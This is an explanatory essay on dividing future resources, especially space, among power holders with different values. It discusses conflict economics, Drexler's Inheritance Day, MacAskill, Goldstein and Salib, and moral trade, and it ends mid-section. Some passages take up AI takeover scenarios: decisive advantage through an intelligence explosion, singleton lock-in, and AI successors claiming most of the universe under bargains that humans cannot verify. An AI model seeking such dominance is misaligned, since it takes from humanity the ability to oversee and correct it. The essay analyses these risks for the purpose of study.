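# Pluralism without rivalry: can a diversity of values last without competition among power holders?

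## What is the difference between divided ownership and rivalry?

In writing about the long-term future, pluralism means that several power holders with different values each shape part of what happens. A power holder is a state, company, group, person or AI system that controls a substantial part of the world's resources. Some people favour a plural future because they think nobody should impose a way of life on others, and some because they doubt that anyone yet knows which values are best. Neither reason determines what the power holders may do to one another, so a plural future could take two very different forms.

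Two worlds could hold the same ten value systems, or views of what makes a life or a society good, with one power holder for each. One view prizes religious devotion, another scientific discovery, and another the greatest possible number of happy minds. In the first world, each power holder has a secure tenth of the resources. It can build its monasteries or laboratories there, and no neighbour can take the land. In the second world, each power holder starts with the same share but can lose it to a stronger neighbour. An observer who counted value systems on the first day would find no difference between the worlds. A century later, the second world might have nine value systems left, or one, and the survivors will have used much of their resources to defend what they own.

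A power holder's share is the portion of resources it controls. Shares are settled when an agreement or rule fixes them and enforcement stops anyone from enlarging a share by force or seizure. A division is the act of assigning settled shares, whether by treaty, allotment, auction or lottery. A contest for shares is open-ended competition in which power holders gain or lose resources through force, seizure or getting there first. Settled shares can still change by consent, as when an owner sells or gives away part of one. The economist Francis Edgeworth drew nearly the same distinction in 1881, when he wrote that a self-interested person can act with the consent of the others affected, which he called contract, or without it, which he called war. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025), a study of conflict, opens with that passage.

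### Values and shares vary separately

How many value systems a world contains is one matter, and whether its shares are secure is another. All four combinations occur.

| | Settled shares | Contest for shares |
|---|---|---|
| **One value system** | Two monasteries of the same order, each with its own endowment | Two mafia clans with the same code, fighting over the same drug trade |
| **Many value systems** | Catholic and Protestant cantons in Switzerland, each with its own laws and taxes | Religious communities in a civil war over one territory |

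People can fight over shares without disagreeing about values. The mafia clans disagree about almost nothing, but they want the same thing and only one of them can have it. Something similar seems to happen between states, since oil near a border does not change anyone's religion but is associated with more conflict. Skaperdas and Vaidya report a finding by Caselli and colleagues that conflict between two countries is three times as likely when only one has oil and it lies very near the border as when neither has any.

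Switzerland shows that a society can move from competing for power to a settled division of it without first agreeing about how to live. Its cantons fought a short civil war in 1847, partly along religious lines, and have since lived with their differences under a common constitution.

### What a contest costs

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, give a simple model of the waste. Two identical parties choose how much to spend on arms to win a prize worth 100. Each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and neither gets its money back. In equilibrium, each spends 25, wins half the time and comes away with 25 on average. If they could agree to split the prize evenly and trust the agreement, each would have 50.

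Each party does best by spending 25 as long as the other does too. If one cut its spending to 12.5 while the other stayed at 25, its chance of winning would drop to one third and its average net gain to about 21. If it instead doubled its spending to 50, its average net gain would be about 17. Together, the two spend the equivalent of half the prize on arms. The sums are the same if they never fight and simply divide the prize in proportion to their arms. With more parties, a larger share of the prize is lost. Garfinkel and Skaperdas extend the formula to any number of parties, and with ten, as in the imagined worlds, each would spend 9 in pursuit of an average prize of 10.

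However, the model overstates the value of the agreed split because it leaves out the resources needed to enforce it, so the 50 is an upper limit. If both sides disarmed completely, either could take everything by arming even slightly, so someone has to stand guard. Skaperdas and Vaidya stress that citizens as well as the state must spend heavily on enforcement to keep property even reasonably secure.

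Actual contests also use up less than half the value of what is contested, presumably because most of the world's property is already fairly secure. World military spending in 2023 was a little over 2 trillion dollars, about 2.3 percent of world output. War itself costs much more. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a study by Benmelech and Monteiro of 115 conflicts over 75 years, which found that economies at war lost a cumulative 13 percent of output on average in the ten years after the fighting began, and 20 percent in civil wars. For comparison, estimates of the cost of taxes distorting people's choices range from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent of output.

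### Three things called competition

People often credit pluralism with the benefits of competition, such as new ideas, pressure on bad rulers and escape from stagnation. But "competition" can mean a contest for shares, market competition or comparison, and an argument that works for one may fail for the others.

In market competition, owners whose property is secure compete for customers, residents or partners. A baker who can't sell his bread, for example, still owns his oven. In *Human Action*, the economist Ludwig von Mises insisted that this kind of competition "is not a fight", though people often describe it in the language of war. Animals that compete for scarce food may starve if they lose, but a seller who loses customers ends up, in Mises's account, in a more modest place than he had hoped for.

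Governments also compete in this way for people and firms that can move. Salmon (2013), in *Horizontal competition in multilevel governmental settings*, points out that territory limits this competition. A firm that undercuts every rival may take the whole market, but a government that undercuts its neighbours' taxes generally cannot, because the neighbours keep their land. The competition also does not force every jurisdiction to adopt the same policies, because people and firms choose among whole packages of taxes, wages, services and rules. A place with strict labour law can make up for it with lower taxes. Salmon mentions Switzerland as an interesting case of places that keep important parts of their own social arrangements while competing.

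Comparison means learning from how others fare, with no resources at stake between the parties. Voters do this when they ask why their taxes are higher than those in a neighbouring jurisdiction, a mechanism economists call yardstick competition. Besley and Case (1992), in *Incumbent Behavior*, tested it on two sets of tax data and found that neighbours' taxes affected both an incumbent's chance of re-election and the taxes that incumbents set. A politician may lose office this way, but the neighbouring government gains nothing from it and may be unaware of it.

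The three overlap somewhat. Skaperdas and Vaidya define conflict as interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against one another, a definition that covers lobbying and lawsuits as well as arms. Owners who cannot invade each other can still spend money to get the rules rewritten in their favour, and part of the contest then continues in another form. But effort against a rival can also benefit others. Athletes entertain a crowd by competing, and employees who compete for a promotion may do useful work. Skaperdas and Vaidya reserve the term "pure conflict" for cases without such benefits to outsiders.

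The case for settling shares depends on which kind of competition produces the benefits. Secure shares would still let a better way of running schools spread if parents see it next door and demand it, but would stop it if it spreads only through well-run societies conquering badly run ones.

### Bostrom's evolution argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even peaceful competition, if it has no limits, could over enough generations remove most of what makes life worth living, and that only a certain kind of world order could prevent this. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) starts from two scenarios, both set in a future where people can become "uploads", minds that run on computers and can copy themselves.

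In one scenario, uploads begin to outsource their mental functions, such as arithmetic, to specialist modules that perform them better. Those who prefer to do their own thinking lose ground to those who outsource more. The process might end in an immensely sophisticated economy that benefits no one, because no one in it is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but constant drudgery displaces play, friendship, art and love because these no longer bring an economic advantage.

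Bostrom argues that the last two centuries, which brought more leisure and wealth, were unusual. Incomes rose because the economy grew faster than the population, and the population grew slowly because humans take years to mature and often want few children. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and a population of uploads might double within days. Without limits on copying, average income would fall towards subsistence, and anyone who spent time on things other than earning and copying would fall behind. Bostrom calls the agents who keep their consciousness and their enjoyments "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing.

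They could lose in two ways. Their competitors might take their property, in which case they die out. Or they might keep everything they own while competitors claim everything that has no owner yet, such as the resources of space, so that the eudaemonic share of the total shrinks towards zero. Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because the lost resources could have done so much good. The distinction matters for pluralism because secure property prevents only the first kind of loss, unless the division also covers resources that nobody has yet reached.

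Bostrom gives two further reasons why a free market might not save the eudaemonic agents. First, their values or their descendants' values might drift. Second, their survival is a public good, so a million people may all want such lives to exist in the far future while each leaves it to the others to pay.

Bostrom thinks it could help to change which ways of life succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds of the valued kind. But a single country that did this would hold back its own economy, and countries that did not would outgrow it. Selection would then continue between countries. Only a power without outside competitors could sustain the policy, so Bostrom concludes that long-term control of evolution requires a "singleton", his term for a world order with one highest-level decision-maker.

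The argument depends mostly on that step, which is open to question. A slow-growing country is in danger if faster-growing ones can take what it has or claim unowned resources before it does. If every share were settled, including shares of unclaimed resources, the country would lose influence by growing slowly, but it would survive. Something would still have to enforce the shares, and it is hard to say whether that enforcer would itself be a singleton. The argument is also conditional. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that the dystopian path isn't the likely one, and he warns that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent.

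### One at the top, many below

A singleton can be compatible with pluralism. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as an order that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful AI, or even a moral code that everyone follows and helps to enforce. Such an order could contain a great variety of independent agents with different aims, much as a liberal democracy does. If the singleton were a machine, it might do no more than guarantee security, and the inhabitants might hardly notice it.

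Whether there is one power holder or many is therefore a separate question from whether there is peace or rivalry. A singleton could guard ten value systems, each with a secure tenth of the resources. It could also impose one creed on everybody, but rivalry would continue because, as Mises observed, people under totalitarian rule compete for the favour of those in power. A world without a singleton may be at war, or it may consist of states that stopped arming against each other long ago.

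The three kinds of competition also appear in Bostrom's list of what a world might lose under a bad singleton. When a state stagnates today, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and the example of happier countries may inspire reform. Invasion belongs to the contest for shares, emigration to market competition, and reform by example to comparison. A bad singleton would shut out all of these. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain different societies within its borders. People could then still move between these societies, borrow from them and compare them, without any society having to fear conquest.

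### Why AI makes the question pressing

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. A party that is slightly ahead when one begins might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. Bostrom considers a singleton a plausible outcome, because the leader could use its technology to keep everyone else from catching up. He adds that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and mind control became good enough to prevent internal challenges. That would be an extreme case of lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse once established.

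Whether a lead becomes decisive depends partly on how long each round of improvement takes. A three-month head start gives the leader time for hundreds of rounds if each takes a few hours, but less than one if training a new system takes half a year. Weaker parties can also join forces against a leader that none of them could resist alone. So some people expect one dominant AI, while others expect many AIs of comparable strength. But this disagreement, too, is about the number of powers at the top. Many equal AIs might respect an agreed division, or they might spend their resources on a permanent standoff.

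The more immediate danger lies in the transition. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that most hopeful visions of the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can, describe the end state but not how we get there. During that period, AI takes over more AI research, the institutions for large-scale bargaining are unfinished, and it is unsettled who will hold power. One worry in the survey is a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives. The two-party model gives some reason to take this seriously, because spending on arms rises in step with the prize, and a prize that the winner may keep forever is extremely large.

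One response is to delay events that risk forcing civilisation onto one trajectory, as the research organisation Forethought recommends in *How to Make the Future Better*. Forethought counts preventing autocracy after AGI among the ways to keep options open. Another response is to fix the shares before anyone can take them all. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed doing this with an equal allotment. The two responses conflict somewhat, because a division that nobody can undo is also a form of lock-in.

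## Who has proposed dividing future resources once, and on what terms?

Drexler set out his proposal in an endnote to *Engines of Creation* (1986), his book about nanotechnology. The book focuses on machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He expected people to use such machines to harvest a trillion times as much solar power as humanity then used, and to build a million times the Earth's land area out of material from the solar system. Nobody owns this material yet, and Drexler wanted a rule for assigning it before anyone could reach it.

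### Inheritance Day

The oldest rule is first come, first served. Settlers have claimed farms and mines by working them, and the philosopher John Locke defended this way of gaining property. Drexler thought self-copying machines would ruin it. One person could release a single machine into space, and its descendants could claim every unowned object by reworking it as soon as they reached it.

A government could give everyone an equal portion of resources and keep redistributing so that the portions stay equal. Drexler objected that the fastest-growing groups would then take an increasing share of the total and shrink everyone's portion. Suppose 99 people in every 100 belong to groups that only replace themselves, while one belongs to a group that doubles every generation. After seven generations, that group would have grown 128-fold and would hold 56 percent of all resources, and each person's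 portion would have shrunk to 44 percent of its original size. After fourteen generations, the group would hold more than 99 percent. Drexler expected portions to keep shrinking until everyone lived at the lowest level at which any group would still reproduce.

His own rule is to divide once, on a day he called Inheritance Day. Every living person would receive an equal share of the resources of space and own it outright, with the right to sell it or give it away. People born later would get no share in the division, so their parents or other willing people would have to provide for them. In the example above, the fast-growing group would still have 1 percent of the resources after seven generations, and each member would have 1/128 of an original share. "Active shields", defensive systems built so that nobody can use them to attack, would protect owners from aggression and theft.

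If a million times the Earth's land area were divided equally among today's eight billion people, each would get about 18,600 square kilometres, nearly the size of Wales.

Drexler also wanted to set a date for the division. He borrowed from the economist Thomas Schelling the idea of a focal point, an answer people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. Equal division is one such answer, and he thought a conspicuous date would also help people agree. He suggested 12 April 2011, fifty years after Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space and thirty years after the first space shuttle flight, so that neither superpower could regard the day as the other's. If someone found a way to raise human reproduction tenfold before then, the division would take effect retroactively, from 12 April of the preceding year. The biochemist James Lewis (2009) called this his favourite among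 the few proposals on the subject, but he thought the date was far too soon for any agreement to be in place, and none had been reached when it passed.

The provision about reproduction was presumably meant to stop people from producing large numbers of heirs before the count. It would matter more if minds could copy themselves in minutes, because a rule of one share per living person would then encourage them to race to make copies. Drexler left the exact meaning of "equal division" to lawyers.

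He expected a world divided this way to stay diverse. He thought that imposing one social system on hostile nuclear powers would invite disaster, and that the choice was "many worlds, or none". Industrial technology had drawn people into large organisations and a global economy, but a small community with self-copying machines could supply its own food, shelter and health care. Some people might live much as in the Stone Age, with a few specially designed plants and animals to ease the hardships. A group whose experiment failed could start again on its own land. And because nobody would redistribute anything after the first day, no group could shrink the others' portions by outbreeding them.

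Inheritance Day would also leave nothing unowned for Bostrom's fast-growing competitors to claim. However, the owners would be individuals rather than communities, so a religious order would have only what its members brought to it, and would last only as long as they and their heirs kept their shares there.

### Paretotopia

Anyone who expects to win a scramble for resources will find an equal division hard to accept. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk about AI and abundance, Drexler (2018) argued that even the likely winner should prefer to share. He calls the range of outcomes in which all parties gain a great deal "Paretotopia".

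A party that gets a small share of future resources can still do very well if the economy grows enough. Suppose A and B each own 50 units of resources. If the economy grows by half, to 150, and A takes 90 percent, B is left with 15 and is much worse off. If the economy grows a thousandfold, to 100,000, and A takes 90 percent, B still has 10,000, two hundred times what it started with.

Drexler assumes that the value of resources to A rises with their logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth as much as the last. If each tenfold increase counts as one point, an even split of the thousandfold economy gives A 50,000 units, a gain of 3 points. Taking 90 percent would be worth 3.26 points, and taking everything 3.30. Doubling its share from half to all therefore adds only a tenth to A's gain.

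A grab may also fail. If failure leaves A with only its original 50 units, A should try to take everything only when it is more than 91 percent sure of success. If the economy grows by only half, the threshold falls to 37 percent, so faster growth makes the gamble harder to justify. War can also leave the loser with less than it had at the start. If A would be left with 5 units in the fast-growing economy, it would need to be 93 percent sure.

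These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of resources. A power holder that wants as many happy minds as possible may value its last unit as much as its first. Taking everything would then be worth about twice as much to it as an even split, so it would gamble on taking everything at any odds better than even, however large the economy became. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists diminishing returns among the assumptions behind abundance arguments of this kind, and notes that the calculation also changes for anyone who cares mostly about having more than others. It adds two further conditions: no party can be strong enough to impose its will alone, and defence must take fewer resources than attack.

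The parties must also believe in the growth before it happens. Drexler conceded that governments would not yet plan on such assumptions. He wanted researchers and unofficial diplomats to draft agreements in advance, so that governments could use them once AI had discredited business as usual.

Drexler's later proposal, Paretotopia, is much less specific about the terms of the division than his 1986 one. Relative wealth could stay as it was, with billionaires building starships and the global poor owning only orbital spacecraft, as long as the other parties find the division reasonably fair. Paretotopia has no Inheritance Day, no formula and no rule about trade, so it is mainly a reason to accept some division.

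### Seizers keepers

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill fears that the resources of space will be divided by "seizers keepers", meaning that whichever country or company grabs them first would hold them indefinitely. He thinks this could squander nearly all the value of the future, since almost all the resources that anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system.

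MacAskill's first preference is to wait. Governments could ban the ownership of certain space resources or require international approval for their use. These rules could take effect only when a set condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. A clause in a new treaty could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, and he thinks its sponsors might meet little resistance today.

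He also recommends agreements that lapse unless the parties renew them. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network, began this way. Its members started negotiating a definitive agreement after five years, and that agreement came into force four years later. The provisional start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

MacAskill expects, though, that the world will not choose to wait, and that large-scale space settlement may begin only a few years after people start to take it seriously. Someone would then have to choose a rule quickly. He raises equal division among all people as a possibility but does not endorse it, because it leaves so much open. Future generations, digital people or even past generations might also deserve shares. Some resources might be better governed collectively, which would require someone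 to design the decision process, and some star systems might be left as nature reserves. It is also unclear whether an owner should be free to create beings that suffer terribly. Inheritance Day is clear that future generations get only what others give them, but it does not settle how owners may treat minds they create.

MacAskill also asks about people who don't want to own a distant star system. *Mapping Positive Visions* describes one response, "Stratified Utopia", which would divide the cosmos according to what people with different values care about. People who want family life, parties and sacred sites mostly want things near the Earth. Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, so they care about the quantity of resources, nearly all of which are far away. If the first group got the inner regions and utilitarians got the outer ones, each could get about 99 percent of what it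 wants. This works only while the two groups' values stay different and neither group controls the allocation.

### Bargains and exits

*Mapping Positive Visions* uses the heading "cosmic bargains" for proposals in which humanity permanently accepts a bounded part of the universe and leaves the rest to its AI successors, in exchange for survival and a good life there. Humans might have some leverage while they still control AI development, and an AI might honour the deal to show others that it keeps its word to weaker parties. But people who could not read the AI's mind would have little reason to trust its promise. If they could read it well enough to verify the promise, they could probably have built an AI that shared their aims, which would make the bargain unnecessary.

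The survey contrasts these bargains with liberal pluralist visions, which have no final settlement. Groups and individuals pursue their own ideas of a good life within a common framework, and everyone keeps the right to leave. The aim is to prevent domination, so a liberal pluralist would not object if everyone freely chose the same way of life. But leaving requires somewhere to go and an authority strong enough to overrule any community that stops its members from leaving, and nobody could leave that authority's jurisdiction.

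A settled share protects a community from its neighbours, and a world could also protect members from their own community by giving them a right to leave. Inheritance Day comes close to doing both, because a woman who owned her share could take it with her when she left. But if she spent it and her grandchildren inherited nothing, they could leave only if another community let them in.

| Proposal | Who receives | What they divide | Can owners trade? | Is it final? | What later generations get |
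|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance Day | Every living person, equally | Resources of space | Yes | Yes | Whatever parents or others give them |
| Paretotopia | All parties, in proportions each finds fair | Gains from growth | Not specified | No, cooperation continues | Not specified |
| Equal division, as MacAskill raises it | All people, perhaps including future or digital people | Resources of space | Undecided | Undecided | Possibly shares of their own |
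| Collective ownership | Everyone jointly | Some or all resources of space | No private shares to trade | Undecided | Depends on the decision process |
| Seizers keepers | The first country or company to arrive | Whatever it can grab | If the holder wishes | In effect | Whatever the holder gives them |
| Cosmic bargain | Humanity and its AI successors | The reachable universe | Not specified | Yes | A life within humanity's part |
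| Liberal pluralist order | Any group or individual | No fixed division | Yes, and people can move | No | A continuing right to leave |

### The case for private claims

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that markets governed by democracies are the best institutions for the far future, including the settlement of space. They think that equal ownership and collective ownership would both waste resources.

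Goldstein and Salib make the familiar objection to collective ownership, that a person who shares something with everyone has little reason to improve it and a strong reason to use it up, although they acknowledge that communities of users sometimes govern a commons well. They object to equal allotment because it lets individual owners hold out. If a power station needs 1,000 adjoining plots with different owners, any one of them can block it or demand most of the profit. Even if each owner is 99.5 percent likely to sell at a fair price, the chance that all of them will is below 1 percent. With 20 owners it would be about 90 percent. Goldstein and Salib therefore favour clear, individual, medium-sized property rights, which they think tend to work best even when the owners got them by being the first to seize them.

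They worry little about a bad initial division because trade can correct it. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can make the most valuable use of them, and an owner who hoards them encourages others to invent substitutes.

The hold-out problem is real but probably smaller than this suggests. A share the size of Wales is large, and because Drexler's shares are transferable, owners could pool them in companies or funds. Goldstein and Salib also predict that AI will greatly reduce the costs of bargaining, which weakens their own objection. By the Coase theorem, if bargaining cost nothing, resources would end up in efficient use whoever owned them first, so equal allotment would be no more wasteful than seizure. Finney (2001), in *Re: Land rights*, applied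 the theorem to Inheritance Day, although he doubted that distant owners could enforce their titles. Some hold-outs would remain even with low bargaining costs, since an owner can still bluff about the lowest price she would accept.

Trade is also better at correcting inefficient ownership than unequal ownership. Someone with nothing to offer cannot buy back a share of the universe, even if she has good plans for it. Goldstein and Salib would address inequality through taxes and transfers instead.

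MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse doubt that parties would trade much if they value each extra unit of resources as much as the last and don't care when they get it. Neither would give up a galaxy except for something at least as large. Goldstein and Salib reply that such parties could still gain from specialising. One civilisation might study propulsion while another learned to turn matter into computers more efficiently. By exchanging results, both could reach and use more of the universe before its expansion carried the rest out of range. That seems right, but such exchanges would make both parties richer without necessarily changing who owns what.

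### When the first claimant is also the strongest

Rockefeller had no army, and the American government could break up Standard Oil because, as Goldstein and Salib note, the company was weaker than the state. Their proposals to tax an owner who has become too large, or to divide the owner's holdings, depend on the state being stronger than the owner.

MacAskill describes how a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority without any military action. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and whoever captured this energy first could gain such superiority. It could then presumably build whatever weapons it liked. If it were a company, its home government might have a few years in which to tax it or break it up. After that, the company would pay taxes only if it chose to. It would trade when that suited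 it, but could refuse to sell anything that might make a rival dangerous, and newcomers could build in space only with its permission. A country that captured the energy first would face no stronger government even at the start.

Seizure also would not reliably produce medium-sized claims. Suppose two parties expand into space at the same rate and one starts a year earlier. If their holdings double every ten years, the early starter ends up with about 52 percent of the total, but if they double every month, it ends up with more than 99.9 percent. Goldstein and Salib's preferred pattern of ownership would then need a rule limiting how much anyone may claim, and someone able to enforce it.

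In their discussion of permanent values, Goldstein and Salib doubt that any institution could become so dominant. They point out that none ever has, and that elections, the separation of powers and individual rights all work to prevent it. But these safeguards restrain power within a country, so a democracy that seized the solar system could keep all of them and still dominate every other country. The lack of a precedent is also limited reassurance, because nobody has yet had the chance to multiply their energy supply a billionfold ahead of everyone else.

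They also doubt that anyone could monopolise energy in space. According to the notes to *Liberalism Forever*, Forethought's podcast interview about the paper, they expect newcomers to be free to enter and add to the supply, and they suggest that property auctions might work better than equal allotment. An auction would suit their argument better than seizure does. The seller could cap what each bidder may buy and share the proceeds equally, giving everyone something of value without creating a billion small plots. But bidders pay only when they cannot take the goods for free, so governments would have to agree on the auction before any of them, or any company, was strong enough to ignore it.

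## Which benefits of pluralism remain when shares are fixed?

Anyone who proposes a division assumes that a divided future is worth having. People who favour pluralism expect many benefits from it, but some of these may come from the struggle that a division would end. To identify these, we can ask which benefits would remain if no share could ever change hands by force or seizure, but people could still trade, move, argue, watch and imitate.

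| Claimed benefit | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Hedge against moral error | If some power holders have bad values, others may have better ones |
| Moral trade | People give up what matters little to them in return for what matters more |
| Better reflection | Power holders hear arguments from equals who disagree with them |
| Learning from different ways of living | People see how others live and copy what works |
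| Freedom to leave | People under a bad regime can move to another |
| Innovation | Rivals look for advantages over one another |
| Discipline | Badly run societies lose people, wealth or territory |
| Checks on power | Power holders stop one another from dominating |

### A hedge against moral error

Suppose a tenth of people hold the best values, and nobody can tell who they are. If a randomly chosen person ruled the world alone, there would be a 0.1 probability that all resources were used according to the best values and a 0.9 probability that none were. If everyone received an equal share of resources instead, a tenth would certainly be used according to the best values. Let a world run entirely on the best values be worth 1, and a world without them 0. Which arrangement is better then depends on how much it is worth to have a tenth of resources used this way.

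| How value depends on the share | Proportional division | Random sole ruler |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With the square root of the share | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| With the square of the share | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Worth nothing below half, everything above | 0 | 0.1 |

If value is proportional to the share, division makes the result certain but does not improve it on average. If value rises with the square root of the share, division is worth three times as much as the gamble. A supporter of sole rule would then have to think the ruler more than 32 percent likely to hold the best values, over three times as likely as a random person. That seems optimistic, since ruthlessness helps people seize power.

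Value would grow like the square root of the resources devoted to the best values if those values were easy to satisfy at first. People who hold them might want to cure every disease, save every species and give everyone a long and interesting life. A tenth of a very rich world's resources could achieve most of that, and further resources would add less and less. Trade could have a similar effect if people with the best values could get what they want from others, who care about different things, by giving up little in return.

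Each added share of resources would be worth more than the last if the best future needed scale or unity. A great project might be worthless with less than half of all resources. Or, by the best values, a world might be ruined if anyone anywhere keeps slaves. A sole ruler with those values could ban slavery everywhere, but if resources were divided among many owners, at least one would probably keep slaves. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) considers moral views that add up good and bad things separately, each only up to a limit. On such a view, a vast future in which some power holders carried out cruel threats might reach both limits, and would then be worth nothing at best.

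Nobody knows which curve is right. But someone who thought the square root and the square equally likely should still choose division, because it would be worth 0.16 on average, compared with 0.1 for the gamble.

The hedge works even if only some people have a share. If ten randomly chosen people divided the world equally, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one of them held the best values, and the arrangement would be worth about 0.25 under the square-root rule. With a hundred people, it would be worth 0.31, almost as much as if everyone had an equal share.

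The hedge remains when shares are fixed, but an open contest would destroy it. Suppose there are ten equal power holders, and one has the best values. With fixed shares, those values are guaranteed a tenth. If the ten instead fight until one is left, and each is equally likely to win, the best values are back to a 0.1 probability of getting everything and a 0.9 probability of getting nothing. The fighting would also leave the winner with a worse world.

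### Trade between moral views

People who disagree about morality can still make deals that both sides consider an improvement. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animal suffering, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each considers the result well worth the small sacrifice.

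Even opponents on the same issue can trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a gun-control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam, which fights poverty. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively. Rebecca would then value the two original donations at a net $500 for gun rights, so she should accept if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights.

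None of this requires anyone to have the power to take anything by force. Both sides do need to know what will happen without a deal, because each compares the offer with that outcome. Settled shares make that outcome easier to predict. In a contest, it depends on who is stronger, so both sides have a reason to arm before they negotiate.

According to Ord, the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Legal penalties or deposits can help with broken promises, but a court can hardly establish what Paul would have done without the deal. The prospect of payment can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop.

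In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc models the temptation to cheat on a deal. Suppose each dollar given to a party is worth 1 to its supporters and minus 1 to its opponents, and each dollar given to public parks is worth 0.5 to everyone. If a Democrat and a Republican each give $100 to their own party, both end up with 0. If they make a deal to give to the parks instead, each gets 100. But if the Democrat breaks the deal and gives to the party, the Democrat gets 150 and the Republican gets minus 50. A rule against seizure would not prevent this, so a divided world would also need a way to enforce contracts. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad.

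Pelc also asked roughly 4,300 Americans whether they would accept such deals with hypothetical donations of $100. In the first survey, 86 percent accepted a deal between Democrats and Republicans, and 73 percent accepted one between opponents on abortion. The second survey took place in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign and included only Democrats and Republicans. Even then, 83 percent accepted, including 78 percent of strong partisans. The most common objection in the first survey, which a quarter of respondents gave as their main reservation, was that they did not trust the other person to keep the deal.

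But it is easy to agree to give up imaginary money, and real markets for such deals have a poor record. A website called Repledge planned to match opposing political donations in 2012 and send them to charity, but according to Pelc it never ran because it lacked funds. It is also unclear whether trading makes opponents like each other more. Pelc suggests in *Moral Trade Under Polarization* that it may foster tolerance, but his January 2025 draft found no statistically significant effect.

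Moral trade is a good way to live with disagreement, but it gives nobody a reason to want more disagreement. As Pelc points out, a person who likes blueberries benefits from a neighbour who prefers raspberries, because they can swap. But a vegetarian would rather have a vegetarian neighbour than a meat eater who will give up meat in exchange for something. Trade also becomes harder when every issue lines up with the same political divide, since opponents then struggle to find a third cause they both support. The case for a variety of values must therefore rest mainly on doubt about which values are right, though trade makes it easier to act on that doubt.

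### Partial agreement and a very good future

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that trade of this kind is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of what is possible. Its premise is that only a narrow range of futures would be that good, so people are unlikely to reach one by accident. They might reach one if nearly everyone adopted the correct moral view and acted on it, but Forethought doubts this will happen.

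People today agree that health and wealth are good, but both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support curing malaria. With far more advanced technology, the person who values only pleasure might want to create minds in a state of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences to satisfy. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot will be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Even people who learn what is right may not want to do it.

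The remaining possibility is that only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, aim at what is best and get most of it through trade. A multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because few other people care about them as much. Similarly, a minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well. The same resources can also serve different groups' values. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they might together create a society of beings both blissful and wise.

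Trade helps much less when both sides always want more resources and want them for incompatible purposes. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods. They have little to offer each other, since nobody can worship both gods at once. Either could make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. If most resources end up with people like Annie and Bob, the value of a share will be close to proportional to its size, and dividing resources will do no better on average than giving them all to a ruler chosen at random.

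MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 percent of its potential value. These arguments, after some revision, raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent, so success is still far from likely even by the most likely route.

Forethought names concentration of power as one obstacle, because a handful of rulers may include no one who supports the correct view. Majority rule could be another, if the majority banned things that it cared little about but a minority valued highly. Fixed shares would protect minorities from such bans only if owners could decide how to use their shares.

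### How many power holders?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates how many power holders would be best. It finds a large benefit from having many, even though it assumes that value is proportional to resources, which means a simple hedge brings no gain on average.

The model has three types of people. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who work for the good of all beings, want to fill the universe with flourishing societies of many kinds. "Rivals" want vast resources for an incompatible purpose, such as making copies of themselves or keeping space untouched. "Easygoers" want a good life near home and care little about distant galaxies. An auction sells the resources of space. Easygoers bid up prices nearby, leaving bodhisattvas and rivals to divide the cheap, distant resources in proportion to their numbers.

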